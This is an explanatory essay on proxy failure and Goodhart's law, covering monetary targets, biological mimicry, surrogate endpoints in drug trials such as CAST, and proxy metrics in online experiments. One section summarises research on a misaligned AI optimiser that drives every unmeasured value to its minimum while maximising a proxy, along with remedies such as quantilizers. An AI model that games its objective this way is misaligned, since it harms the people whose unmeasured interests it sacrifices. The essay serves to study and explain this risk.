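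Engineers are also trying to shorten the delay further or automate the response. *A refined phenomenological model of viscoelastic clot formation and lysis* predicts the curve a viscoelastic test would produce, and its developers hope to use the prediction to regulate clot strength automatically. In *An Automated Hardware-in-Loop Testbed for Evaluating Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, a program replaced lost fluid in a mechanical model of a bleeding patient. When the program sampled the pressure slowly, it tended to overshoot its target, which prolonged the simulated bleeding. It did not tend to overshoot when it sampled more often. Neither system has been used to treat a patient yet.

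The clearest survival benefit has come from tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of fibrin and that doctors can give without a clotting test. The CRASH-2 trial, published in 2010, gave it or a placebo to about 20,000 injured adults whom doctors judged to be bleeding heavily or at risk of it. Within four weeks, 14.5 per cent of those given the drug had died in hospital, compared with 16.0 per cent of those given the placebo. A later analysis found that the benefit depended on early treatment. Among patients treated within an hour of injury, 5.3 per cent died of bleeding with the drug and 7.7 per cent with the placebo. Among those treated after more than three hours, 4.4 per cent died of bleeding with the drug and 3.1 per cent with the placebo.

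## Why a signal can fail once it is used for control

Proxy failure occurs when a proxy signal improves or reaches its target but the intended outcome does not follow. This can happen without anyone cheating, as when normally working platelets form a clot on a ruptured plaque. Proxies fail for at least four reasons, and a fix for one can be useless for another.

### Four causes

A proxy signal can fail when circumstances change but the controller does not. Sweetness is a proxy for energy because the sweet receptor responds to the shape of sugar molecules. As John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, aspartame also fits the receptor and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Sweetness became a worse guide to energy when manufacturers began adding such molecules to food. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the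 goal. The receptor evolved to detect sugar, but a dieter buys aspartame because it adds almost no calories.

Choosing the highest readings also selects for errors, even if nothing has changed. Suppose that proxy = value + noise, where value and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variances. Then

expected value = proxy × var(value) / (var(value) + var(noise)) = proxy / 2

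Cases with a reading of 4 have an average value of 2, because a reading that high usually requires both a high value and a large positive error. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a value of 4, but the proxy still works here, since a higher reading means a higher expected value.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the outcome and the ordinary sensor error each have a variance of 1, and a sensor fault adds 6 to the reading in one case in 100. Among cases with a reading of 4, the average outcome is about 1.5. Among cases with a reading of 6, it is only 0.04, because nearly 99 per cent of them are faults. A controller that keeps searching for higher readings therefore ends up choosing faults.

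A controller can also change the proxy without changing the outcome. If a valve in the basement sends water through the flow meter and back to the pump, opening it raises the litre count without filling the tank. A learning controller that repeats whatever raises the count will eventually open that valve. John and colleagues describe drug addiction in similar terms. Dopamine normally helps the brain value an action by its results, but many addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, which strengthens the habit of taking them regardless of their other effects on the person.

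Finally, other agents may gain by producing the signal. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, paid residents for rat tails as evidence of dead rats. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

Halving each reading corrects the estimate in the noise example, but we can't tell which rats are dead by halving the count of tails. After circumstances change, new data on how the signal relates to the outcome can repair a proxy. But if other agents are gaming the signal, they can adapt to the repair too.

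David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed a similar classification in 2018. They call the selection of ordinary noise "regressional", the breakdown at extreme readings "extremal", the bypass route "causal" and gaming "adversarial". John and colleagues object that only the third is called "causal", although a robot that acts on a faulty inference also changes the world. All four categories concern the effects of optimisation, so they exclude changes that would have happened without it.

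### Mimicry

Evolution can produce gaming without intention. Many harmless hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave them alone. Suppose a hoverfly is worth one meal to a bird and a sting costs the equivalent of nine. If a fraction *q* of striped insects are hoverflies, attacking one pays only when

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 9

or when *q* exceeds 90 per cent. The mimics can outnumber the wasps nine to one before the bird does better by ignoring the stripes. This is the smoke detector rule again, and it means that a signal for a serious danger can survive a great deal of imitation.

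Weeding has produced weeds that mimic crops. A farmer who pulls up whatever looks different from the crop leaves the weeds that resemble it most, and those weeds produce the next year's seeds. This method of control therefore selects for weeds that escape it. Biologists call the result Vavilovian mimicry.

John and colleagues describe Dakota McCoy and David Haig's theory that mothers originally used luteinising hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Under this theory, embryos then evolved a mimic of the hormone, chorionic gonadotropin. Mothers evolved to require more hormone, and embryos to make more of it, in a form that lasts longer in the blood. McCoy and Haig call such an arms race a "proxy treadmill". The evidence consists of traces in the genomes of primates and horses, so the order of events is inferred.

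A signal is harder to fake if the outcome directly causes it, or if only fit animals can produce it. Biologists often cited red plumage as an honest signal, since birds need scarce carotenoid pigments to make it. But some males have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment. Biologists still disagree about how often competition keeps such signals honest. Selection favours choosers that aren't fooled, but an imperfect signal can persist if a better one takes too much effort to obtain.

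### Goodhart's law and the money supply

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy, where a change in interest rates can take about two years to have its full effect on inflation. In the 1970s several central banks therefore guided policy by the growth of the money supply, which they could measure much sooner and which had moved with spending and prices in the past. The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity" tends to collapse when policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later simplification. Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that it loses the original point about proxies for the internal state of a complex system.

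In 1980 the British government set a target of 7 to 11 per cent for the growth of £M3, a measure of money that included most bank deposits in sterling. £M3 grew by well over 15 per cent in the first year. Inflation fell from about 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983, although the old relationship between £M3 and inflation implied that it would be high.

Earlier controls had helped distort £M3. A scheme called the corset penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, so banks arranged credit in forms that £M3 did not count. When the government abolished the scheme in 1980, much of this credit returned to the banks' books and £M3 jumped. Deregulation and high interest rates also changed how much money people wanted to hold, so the episode combined gaming with a change in circumstances. The government gave up the £M3 target later in the decade and adopted an inflation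 target in 1992.

A statistical relationship can also disappear because the control is working. Suppose a heater keeps a room at exactly 20 °C. It burns more fuel on cold days, but the indoor temperature never varies, so fuel use and indoor temperature show no correlation. An observer might conclude that the heater has no effect. Likewise, if a central bank offset every disturbance to inflation, its actions would seem unrelated to inflation. So a vanished correlation is weak evidence that the causal link has broken.

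Davies concludes that policymakers should target what they care about, as a thermostat does. This works for a thermostat because a room warms within minutes. A central bank that responded only to current inflation would act too late, because its decisions take much longer to affect prices.

In 1997 the Swedish economist Lars Svensson proposed targeting the bank's own inflation forecast. Let *π* be inflation, *y* the amount by which output exceeds its sustainable level, and *r* the inflation-adjusted interest rate, measured from its neutral level. Leaving out shocks, Svensson's simplest model has

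inflation next year = *π* + *ay*

excess output next year = *by* − *cr*

and so

inflation in two years = *π* + *a*(1 + *b*)*y* − *acr*

The bank chooses the *r* that makes the last line equal the target. If inflation is 3 per cent, the target is 2 per cent, *y* is zero and *ac* is 0.5, it sets *r* at 2 percentage points. In feedback control terms, the forecast is a forward model's prediction of policy's effects. It uses all the information the bank considers relevant, whereas money growth is a single indicator.

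The forecast depends on the accuracy of the model. If the true value of *ac* is 0.25, inflation settles at 2.5 per cent while the forecast stays at exactly 2, and the bank finds out two years later. The bank also produces the forecast, so it could avoid an unpopular rate rise by changing its assumptions. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford showed in 1997 that tying policy to private forecasts instead can be self-defeating. If private forecasters expect the bank to succeed, they will predict inflation on target, and the bank will no longer be able to tell from their forecasts what to correct.

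Unforeseen shocks can also make forecasts wrong. In May 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to return to about 2 per cent in the medium term, but it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, partly because of the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecast targeting still has a safeguard that money targets lacked, because the bank can later compare its inflation forecast with actual inflation.

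### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism underlies rat bounties, school tests, peacock tails and addiction. Their theory has four terms.

- The *regulator* pursues a goal by giving feedback to agents. It may be a government, a market, a peahen or a circuit in the brain.
- The *goal* is the state that the regulator seeks to bring about, consciously or not.
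- An *agent* is whatever the regulator rewards or selects. It need not be conscious, but it must have several ways of producing the proxy.
- The *proxy* is something that each agent produces or displays, and the regulator bases its feedback on it instead of on the goal itself.

Regulators need proxies because they must rank their options to choose one, even though they often can't observe the goal and can't foresee every consequence of an action.

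Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough for the proxy and the goal to have partly separate causes. Agents then shift towards whatever produces the proxy with the least effort. The Lincoln Electric Company once paid typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. John and colleagues also suggest that the risk grows with the system's complexity, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, and they offer no formal model of the whole mechanism.

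Pressure on a signal doesn't always make it fail. A sales department may inflate its figures, but a company that tolerates this for long may go bankrupt, so competition between companies limits how far the figures can drift. Regulators can also reduce the pressure by making less depend on the signal. In economic models of pay, the more easily employees can distort a measure, the less their pay should depend on it, which may explain why so many employers pay fixed wages.

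Many of the body's proxy signals don't meet the first condition. Competition doesn't favor water that triggers a stronger hydration signal in the throat, or collagen that attracts more platelets. These signals can mislead, but nothing steadily pushes them away from the outcome. Food products are different, because shops keep stocking the ones that sell. A recipe that tastes good but isn't very filling may outsell its rivals even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

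In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues argue that a proxy can fail even without feedback that widens the gap between it and the goal. Scientific publishers, for example, make profits of 20 to 40 per cent, partly because they do not pay the researchers who write and review their papers, so profit was a poor measure of their performance from the start.

Another commentator describes proxy failure as two adaptive controllers acting on each other. The regulator adjusts its feedback to the agent, and the agent adjusts its signal to the feedback, so which of them has failed depends on whose goal one adopts. This description fits the embryo and its mother well, but it fits the noise example less well because the measured cases there do not respond to the controller.

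Heuristics, or rules of thumb, also rely on proxies, but feedback from the agents doesn't cause them to fail, perhaps because regulator and agents share the same goals. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays steady, without calculating where the ball will land. The ball has no goals, so the rule doesn't need shared goals, and it is enough that nothing gains by misleading the fielder.

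George Ainslie's commentary in the same issue concerns the timing of rewards. Addictive and healthy choices depend on the same reward process, so Ainslie distinguishes them by whether the preference lasts. People and animals tend to discount delayed rewards roughly as

present value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

If *k* is 1 per day, a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later have present values of 4.5 and 7.1 ten days before the smaller one arrives, so the person prefers the larger. On the day the smaller reward arrives, the values are 50 and 25, and the person prefers the smaller. The preference reverses two days before that. If each day of delay reduced both values by the same percentage, their ratio would stay fixed and the preference would never reverse. A person may therefore pursue a proxy with an immediate reward instead of the slow outcome, even when they know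 exactly how the two are related.

### What a maximiser does to everything it leaves out

Animal welfare researchers long relied on stress hormones, which are a poor measure of whether an animal is enjoying itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues such an incomplete measure. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people value, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but they all use the same limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

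Their example is a service that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes that people value equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100, and no amount can fall below zero. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. If the optimiser keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being, the totals change as follows.

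| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy tracks utility well for more than half the way. The last 1 per cent of improvement in the proxy then removes all the remaining diversity and well-being, leaving utility below its starting point.

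Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at a maximum of the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its lowest possible level. If one were not, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource for something the proxy includes. They also show that utility falls without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means roughly that moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any chosen standard.

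In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose there are two goods, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, with a true utility of *x* + *y* and the limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximising *x* alone drives *y* to zero and *x* to 4.25. That is a loss if both goods started at 3, but a gain if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation will leave people worse off. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Compressing the same utilities into a scale from 0 to 1 would therefore violate it, even though the ranking of outcomes would not change.

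Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

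Actual Balance explains the loss better than compactness does, but it is stronger than necessary. In the recommendation example, a state with no diversity and 5.8 of each other attribute has a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting value of 16. The same is true of a state with no well-being, so Actual Balance does not hold, yet maximising the proxy still lowers utility to 14.14. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the starting state. Checking either condition requires some knowledge of true utility, and the proxy was used because true utility is hard to measure.

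The results describe the end of an optimisation process and don't show how soon the harm begins. They also assume that the optimiser can convert every good the proxy omits into more of the proxy. A thirsty mouse can't do this, because its stomach and its need for food and safety limit how much it drinks. The model applies better to a system with wide control over resources and a proxy it can always increase.

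Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but nobody has a full list of those attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest updating the proxy to count whatever currently yields the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, the proxy would count revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the optimiser should stop. If the designer always picks the attributes that yield the most and the least, and the optimiser leaves the rest alone, the process reaches the best state. Neth objects that someone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy.

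A less demanding rule is to stop when things get worse. Neth thinks this plausible but warns that the harm may appear late or have another cause. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 1 a month. Utility peaks after four months and reaches its lowest point just after six. If reports arrive one month late, the decline starts to show after five months, when utility is still 19.5. If they arrive three months late, it starts to show after seven months, when utility has already passed its lowest point. The rule therefore works only if the optimiser moves slowly compared with the dead time.

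### Stopping at a threshold

An animal stops eating or drinking when a proxy signal is strong enough, and one might expect this to be safer than maximising the signal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimisation power among the remedies researchers have proposed for badly specified objectives.

The noise example shows when a threshold helps. One controller examines 100 cases and takes the highest reading. Another takes the first case that reads above 2, which it finds after about 13 tries. The average true value of the chosen case is:

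| Rule | Ordinary noise only | One case in 100 has a fault that adds 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 100 readings | 1.77 | about 0.85 |
| First reading above 2 | 1.32 | 1.17 |

The maximiser does better with ordinary noise, because even an inflated reading is good evidence, but the threshold does better with rare faults because it usually stops before it meets one. The threshold also has to be in the right place. In the recommendation example, stopping at a proxy of 10 gives the best possible result, while stopping at 14 gives no gain.

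A related method, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" (2016), picks at random from the top fraction of the actions that a trusted source might take. If the fraction is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. Maximising offers no such guarantee. The guarantee helps little if ten times the harm would be a disaster.

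A bounded stop rule prevents a controller from sacrificing everything else for a slightly better reading, but it does not make the reading accurate. A drinker whose throat signal overestimates each swallow still stops too early, and people can use a rat farm to fill a quota of 100 rat tails as easily as to exploit an unlimited bounty. The rule also limits the proxy rather than the action, so a pump set to stop at 100 litres will run until the tank overflows if its flow meter jams at 40. Preventing this requires a separate limit on the action, such as a timer.

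Adding a second stop signal reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose each signal independently has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the action too early and a 5 per cent chance of failing to stop it. If either signal is enough, the action fails to stop only 0.25 per cent of the time but ends too early nearly 10 per cent of the time. Requiring both signals reverses these figures. The better choice depends on whether the action can start again. An animal that stops drinking too soon can drink again if its blood is still too concentrated, but it can't take back water it has already absorbed.

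## Early measures of late results in clinical trials and online experiments

Finding out whether a cancer drug lengthens lives may take years, but scans show within months whether tumours are shrinking. A video service wants to know whether people will still be subscribers next year, but its experiment ends after two weeks. In both cases, someone must decide whether to act on an early measure or wait for the result that matters. Doctors call this measure a surrogate endpoint, and online companies call it a proxy metric.

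The smoke detector rule applies to this choice, but the cost of each mistake grows with time. Suppose a drug works with probability *p*, and each year of use brings a gain *g* if it works and a loss *h* if it doesn't. Waiting for the full result takes *T* years, and removing an approved drug that fails takes *T*′ years. Early approval is then the better choice when

*p* × *gT* > (1 − *p*) × *hT*′

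If *g* equals *h*, the result takes three years and removing a failed drug takes five, *p* has to exceed 62.5 per cent.

### When an early measure can replace a late one

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard in 1989. As *Informed decision-making* explains, a test that finds no effect of treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome. Prentice's main criterion is then

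P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Prentice's criterion requires that, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve our prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Prentice stated the criterion for the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time, but the idea is the same.

A surrogate can be closely related to the outcome and still fail this test. Suppose that frequent extra heartbeats are a warning sign after a heart attack, and that a drug suppresses them in most patients but also raises everyone's risk of death by 5 percentage points through a separate effect.

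| | Patients with frequent extra beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6.0% |
| Drug | 10% | 15% | 7% | 7.8% |

Someone who looked only at the extra beats would expect the drug to cut deaths from 6 to 2.8 per cent, but it raises them to 7.8 per cent. In both rows, patients with frequent extra beats die more often, so extra beats would appear to be a good predictor of death in a study of either group. Prentice's criterion fails because a patient with few extra beats has a 2 per cent risk of death without the drug and a 7 per cent risk with it.

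Checking the criterion requires the data on deaths that the surrogate was meant to replace. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug can also fail it for another drug with a side effect the first lacked. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* says it remains important as a concept but has limited use in practice.

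A treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome even if it affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose a video service starts playing the next episode automatically. Half its users watch three more hours a week, and each extra hour makes them 1 percentage point less likely to stay, because they regret the time. The other half find the feature annoying and watch an hour less, which makes them 2 points less likely to stay. Average viewing rises by an hour, while the share of users who stay falls by 2.5 points. Statisticians call any such reversal the surrogate paradox.

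### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early measures into a single prediction of the late outcome, which they call a surrogate index. Building the index takes three steps.

1. In past data that include both early measures and late outcomes, fit a model that predicts the outcome *Y* from the early measures *S* and background facts *X*, such as age. Call its prediction *μ*(*S*, *X*).
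2. Run a new experiment just long enough to collect the early measures, and compute *μ*(*S*, *X*) for every participant.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions for estimating a late outcome from early measures. First, treatment in the experiment must be as good as random once background facts are taken into account. Second, the early measures together must satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, the relation between the early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the past data as in the experiment.

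Adding more early measures makes the second assumption more plausible, because they can capture more of the ways a treatment affects the outcome. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can still fail if something unmeasured affects both the early measures and the outcome, even when the measures capture all of those ways. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service more both this week and next year. A model fitted to their behaviour will overstate how much an extra hour of use this week increases use next year.

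Athey and colleagues applied the index to a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error about 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a commercial test of discounts for digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. After the first month of data, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting discounts by their effect on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy.

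The index's smaller standard error can mislead. The index ignores all variation in the outcome that the early measures do not predict. If the early measures explain a tenth of the variation between people, the index's standard error is about a third of the direct estimate's, leaving aside any error in the fitted model. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, who warned that these narrow intervals do not account for the chance that the assumptions are false. The report also notes that the *Globe* study had little power to detect a difference between discounts chosen with the index and those chosen with the true outcome.

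In a larger test at Netflix, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared the index with results after two months in 200 experiments. The two led to the same conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the changes for which the index showed a significant gain, 79 per cent also showed one at two months. The index detected 65 per cent of all significant gains at two months.

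Together, these three figures imply that only about a tenth of the comparisons showed a gain at two months, so a rule of never launching would have agreed with the two-month results about 90 per cent of the time. The precision of 79 per cent is better evidence for the index. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in those results, and two months is short for a subscription business.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

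The heartbeat example above simplifies a real case. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats from its main pumping chambers, and survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors also had a plausible mechanism. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, the extra beats can degenerate into fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Drugs that suppressed the beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

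The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tested whether encainide, flecainide or moricizine suppressed each patient's extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, and 1,727 of 2,309 had done so by the end of March 1989. The trial randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

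The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of 10 months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989. A later count, which included more patients, found 63 deaths among 755 people on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

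Every patient in the comparison had responded to a drug, so an initial failure to suppress the extra beats can't explain the deaths. Forty-three patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo, so drugs that suppressed a mild arrhythmia apparently made fatal ones more likely. Another 17 on the drugs died of other heart problems, compared with 5 on placebo. The researchers could not establish how the drugs caused the harm.

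CAST did not show that extra beats are a poor sign of risk in untreated patients. Its results are also weak evidence about patients unlike those it enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended that warning to many other heart conditions that CAST did not study.

### How much time surrogates save in cancer trials

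Cancer trials commonly use two surrogates. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that surrogates shortened the trials behind American cancer drug approvals by about 11 months on average, compared with waiting for overall survival data.

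Patients whose tumours shrink usually live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but they may have had milder cancers to begin with. A more useful test is whether drugs with larger effects on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, also have larger effects on survival. In 2015, Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed such comparisons across trials and found 65 correlations between a surrogate and survival. Thirty-four were 0.7 or lower, and 15 were 0.85 or higher. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in survival effects unexplained.

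Some of these weak correlations may understate how much the drugs help, because patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer has grown, which narrows the difference in survival. That explanation does not fit a drug such as Pepaxto, a treatment for the bone marrow cancer myeloma. In its confirmatory trial, Pepaxto delayed progression, but median survival was 19.8 months with Pepaxto and 25.0 months with the comparison drug. Chance could explain the difference in survival, but the trial showed no sign of the benefit that the delay in progression had suggested.

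### Accelerated approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. Under this program, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

The FDA counts approvals by use, since one drug may treat several cancers. In the summer of 2026, FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* listed 125 confirmed cancer uses, and FDA's *Ongoing* listed 56 still awaiting confirmation. FDA's *Withdrawn* listed 31 withdrawals through the end of 2024, and IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) reports three more between April and June 2026. The IntuitionLabs report also includes a count for all diseases by the nonprofit Friends of Cancer Research.

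| Accelerated approvals since 1992 | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, to summer 2026 | 125 (58%) | 34 (16%) | 56 (26%) |
| All diseases, to end of 2024 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |

Of the cancer uses with a final result, 79 per cent were confirmed, but often on the basis of another surrogate. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed, for more than five years, 46 cancer uses approved between 2013 and 2017. In confirmatory trials, 20 improved survival or quality of life, 19 did not, and seven had no results yet. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval that the study examined, 29 were based on surrogates.

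The case for early approval therefore depends on what counts as success. The rule at the start of this section gave a threshold of 62.5 per cent when the result takes three years, removing a failed drug takes five, and gains and losses are equal. A confirmation rate of 79 per cent is above that threshold, but a success rate of 51 per cent (20 of the 39 uses with results) is below it. The threshold would be lower for patients with no other treatment, because they have more to gain and less to lose. A survival benefit may also be unproven only because nobody has measured survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Survival improved for 27, did not demonstrably improve for 30 and was unknown for 33.

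The benefits can still be large in total. ICER's *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months per patient, though a few drugs probably account for most of the gain. ICER also reports that conversion to full approval took a median of 3.2 years. This is much longer than the 11 months that Chen and colleagues estimated, partly because it measures something different, including the time needed to organise and finish a second trial. Companies also have less reason to hurry once they can sell the drug.

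Many drugs that rely on surrogates never go through this process. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study that found most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. A regular approval does not normally require the company to confirm the benefit later.

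### Choosing a proxy metric for an online experiment

Large online platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most lasting no more than a few weeks. In each experiment, the company shows a changed version of its service to a randomly chosen group of users. In a typical case, it uses a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking of posts will affect the number of daily users six months later.

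Clicks respond quickly and strongly to most changes, so they are easy to measure precisely, but they may say little about who stays. Return visits are closer to the goal but change less, and noise can hide the effect. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across past experiments, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true long-term effect. Let *r* be the share of the variation in measured proxy effects that is real and not noise. The measured proxy effect then has a correlation with the long-term effect of

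*ρ*√*r*

Suppose *r* is 0.8 for clicks and 0.2 for return visits in an experiment of the usual size. With ten times as many users, the noise variance would fall to a tenth.

| Proxy metric | *ρ* | *ρ*√*r*, usual size | *ρ*√*r*, ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Clicks are the better proxy in an experiment of the usual size, but return visits are better once the experiment is more than about 2.75 times that size. So the best proxy may depend on the experiment's size, even for one company with one goal.

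Chance differences between groups can distort estimates of *ρ* from past experiments. If the treated group happens to contain keener users, its early and late results will both be high, even if the change did nothing. If a company shuffles its users into fake treatment groups, the early and late "effects" will still be correlated. One solution is to split each experiment's users randomly in two, and take the proxy effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other. Both halves reflect the real effect, but the chance differences between groups in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

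The best proxy is often an early reading of the outcome itself, such as using daily users in the first week to predict daily users later. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate measures often do no better. Managers also want to know why a metric moved, which is hard to tell from a complicated index. Early readings work badly for new products and for rare events such as holiday bookings, where searches may be more informative.

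Even a good early measurement can be far smaller than the final effect. In the experts' experience, a change in how a social network ranks content takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final value exponentially, 15 per cent of it is visible after one week and 28 per cent after two. The company could multiply the first week's effect by nearly seven to estimate the final effect, but that would multiply the noise as well. Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5 per cent.

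The experts agreed that effects seldom change sign, and Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment with significant results in opposite directions. The exceptions mostly involve quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue, or prices. YouTube, for example, lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. A two-week experiment would probably have led YouTube to abandon the change.

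Facebook found the reverse when it removed most of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items than usual, and most measures of their activity were up. After two years, they were less active than other users. Such cases may be overrepresented in published work because they are interesting, but companies rarely run experiments long enough to find them, so their true frequency is uncertain.

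### Recommending before the results are complete

A recommendation system makes the same kind of choice many times a day. Suppose a podcast service wants to recommend shows that people will keep returning to for two months. If it waits two months to judge each new show, it learns slowly, but if it promotes whatever people click on today, it may favour shows they soon abandon.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) updates a prediction as each partial result arrives, which avoids choosing between these. Suppose new listeners to past shows returned on an average of 10 days out of 60, and the averages for different shows had a standard deviation of 4 days. Suppose also that the 60-day total had a correlation of 0.8 with first-week listening and 0.95 with listening over 30 days. For a new show with many listeners, the prediction might develop like this.

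| Age of the data | Listening so far, compared with other shows | Predicted days out of 60 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 10 | 4 |
| 7 days | 1.5 standard deviations above average | 14.8 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 1 standard deviation above average | 13.8 | 1.2 |

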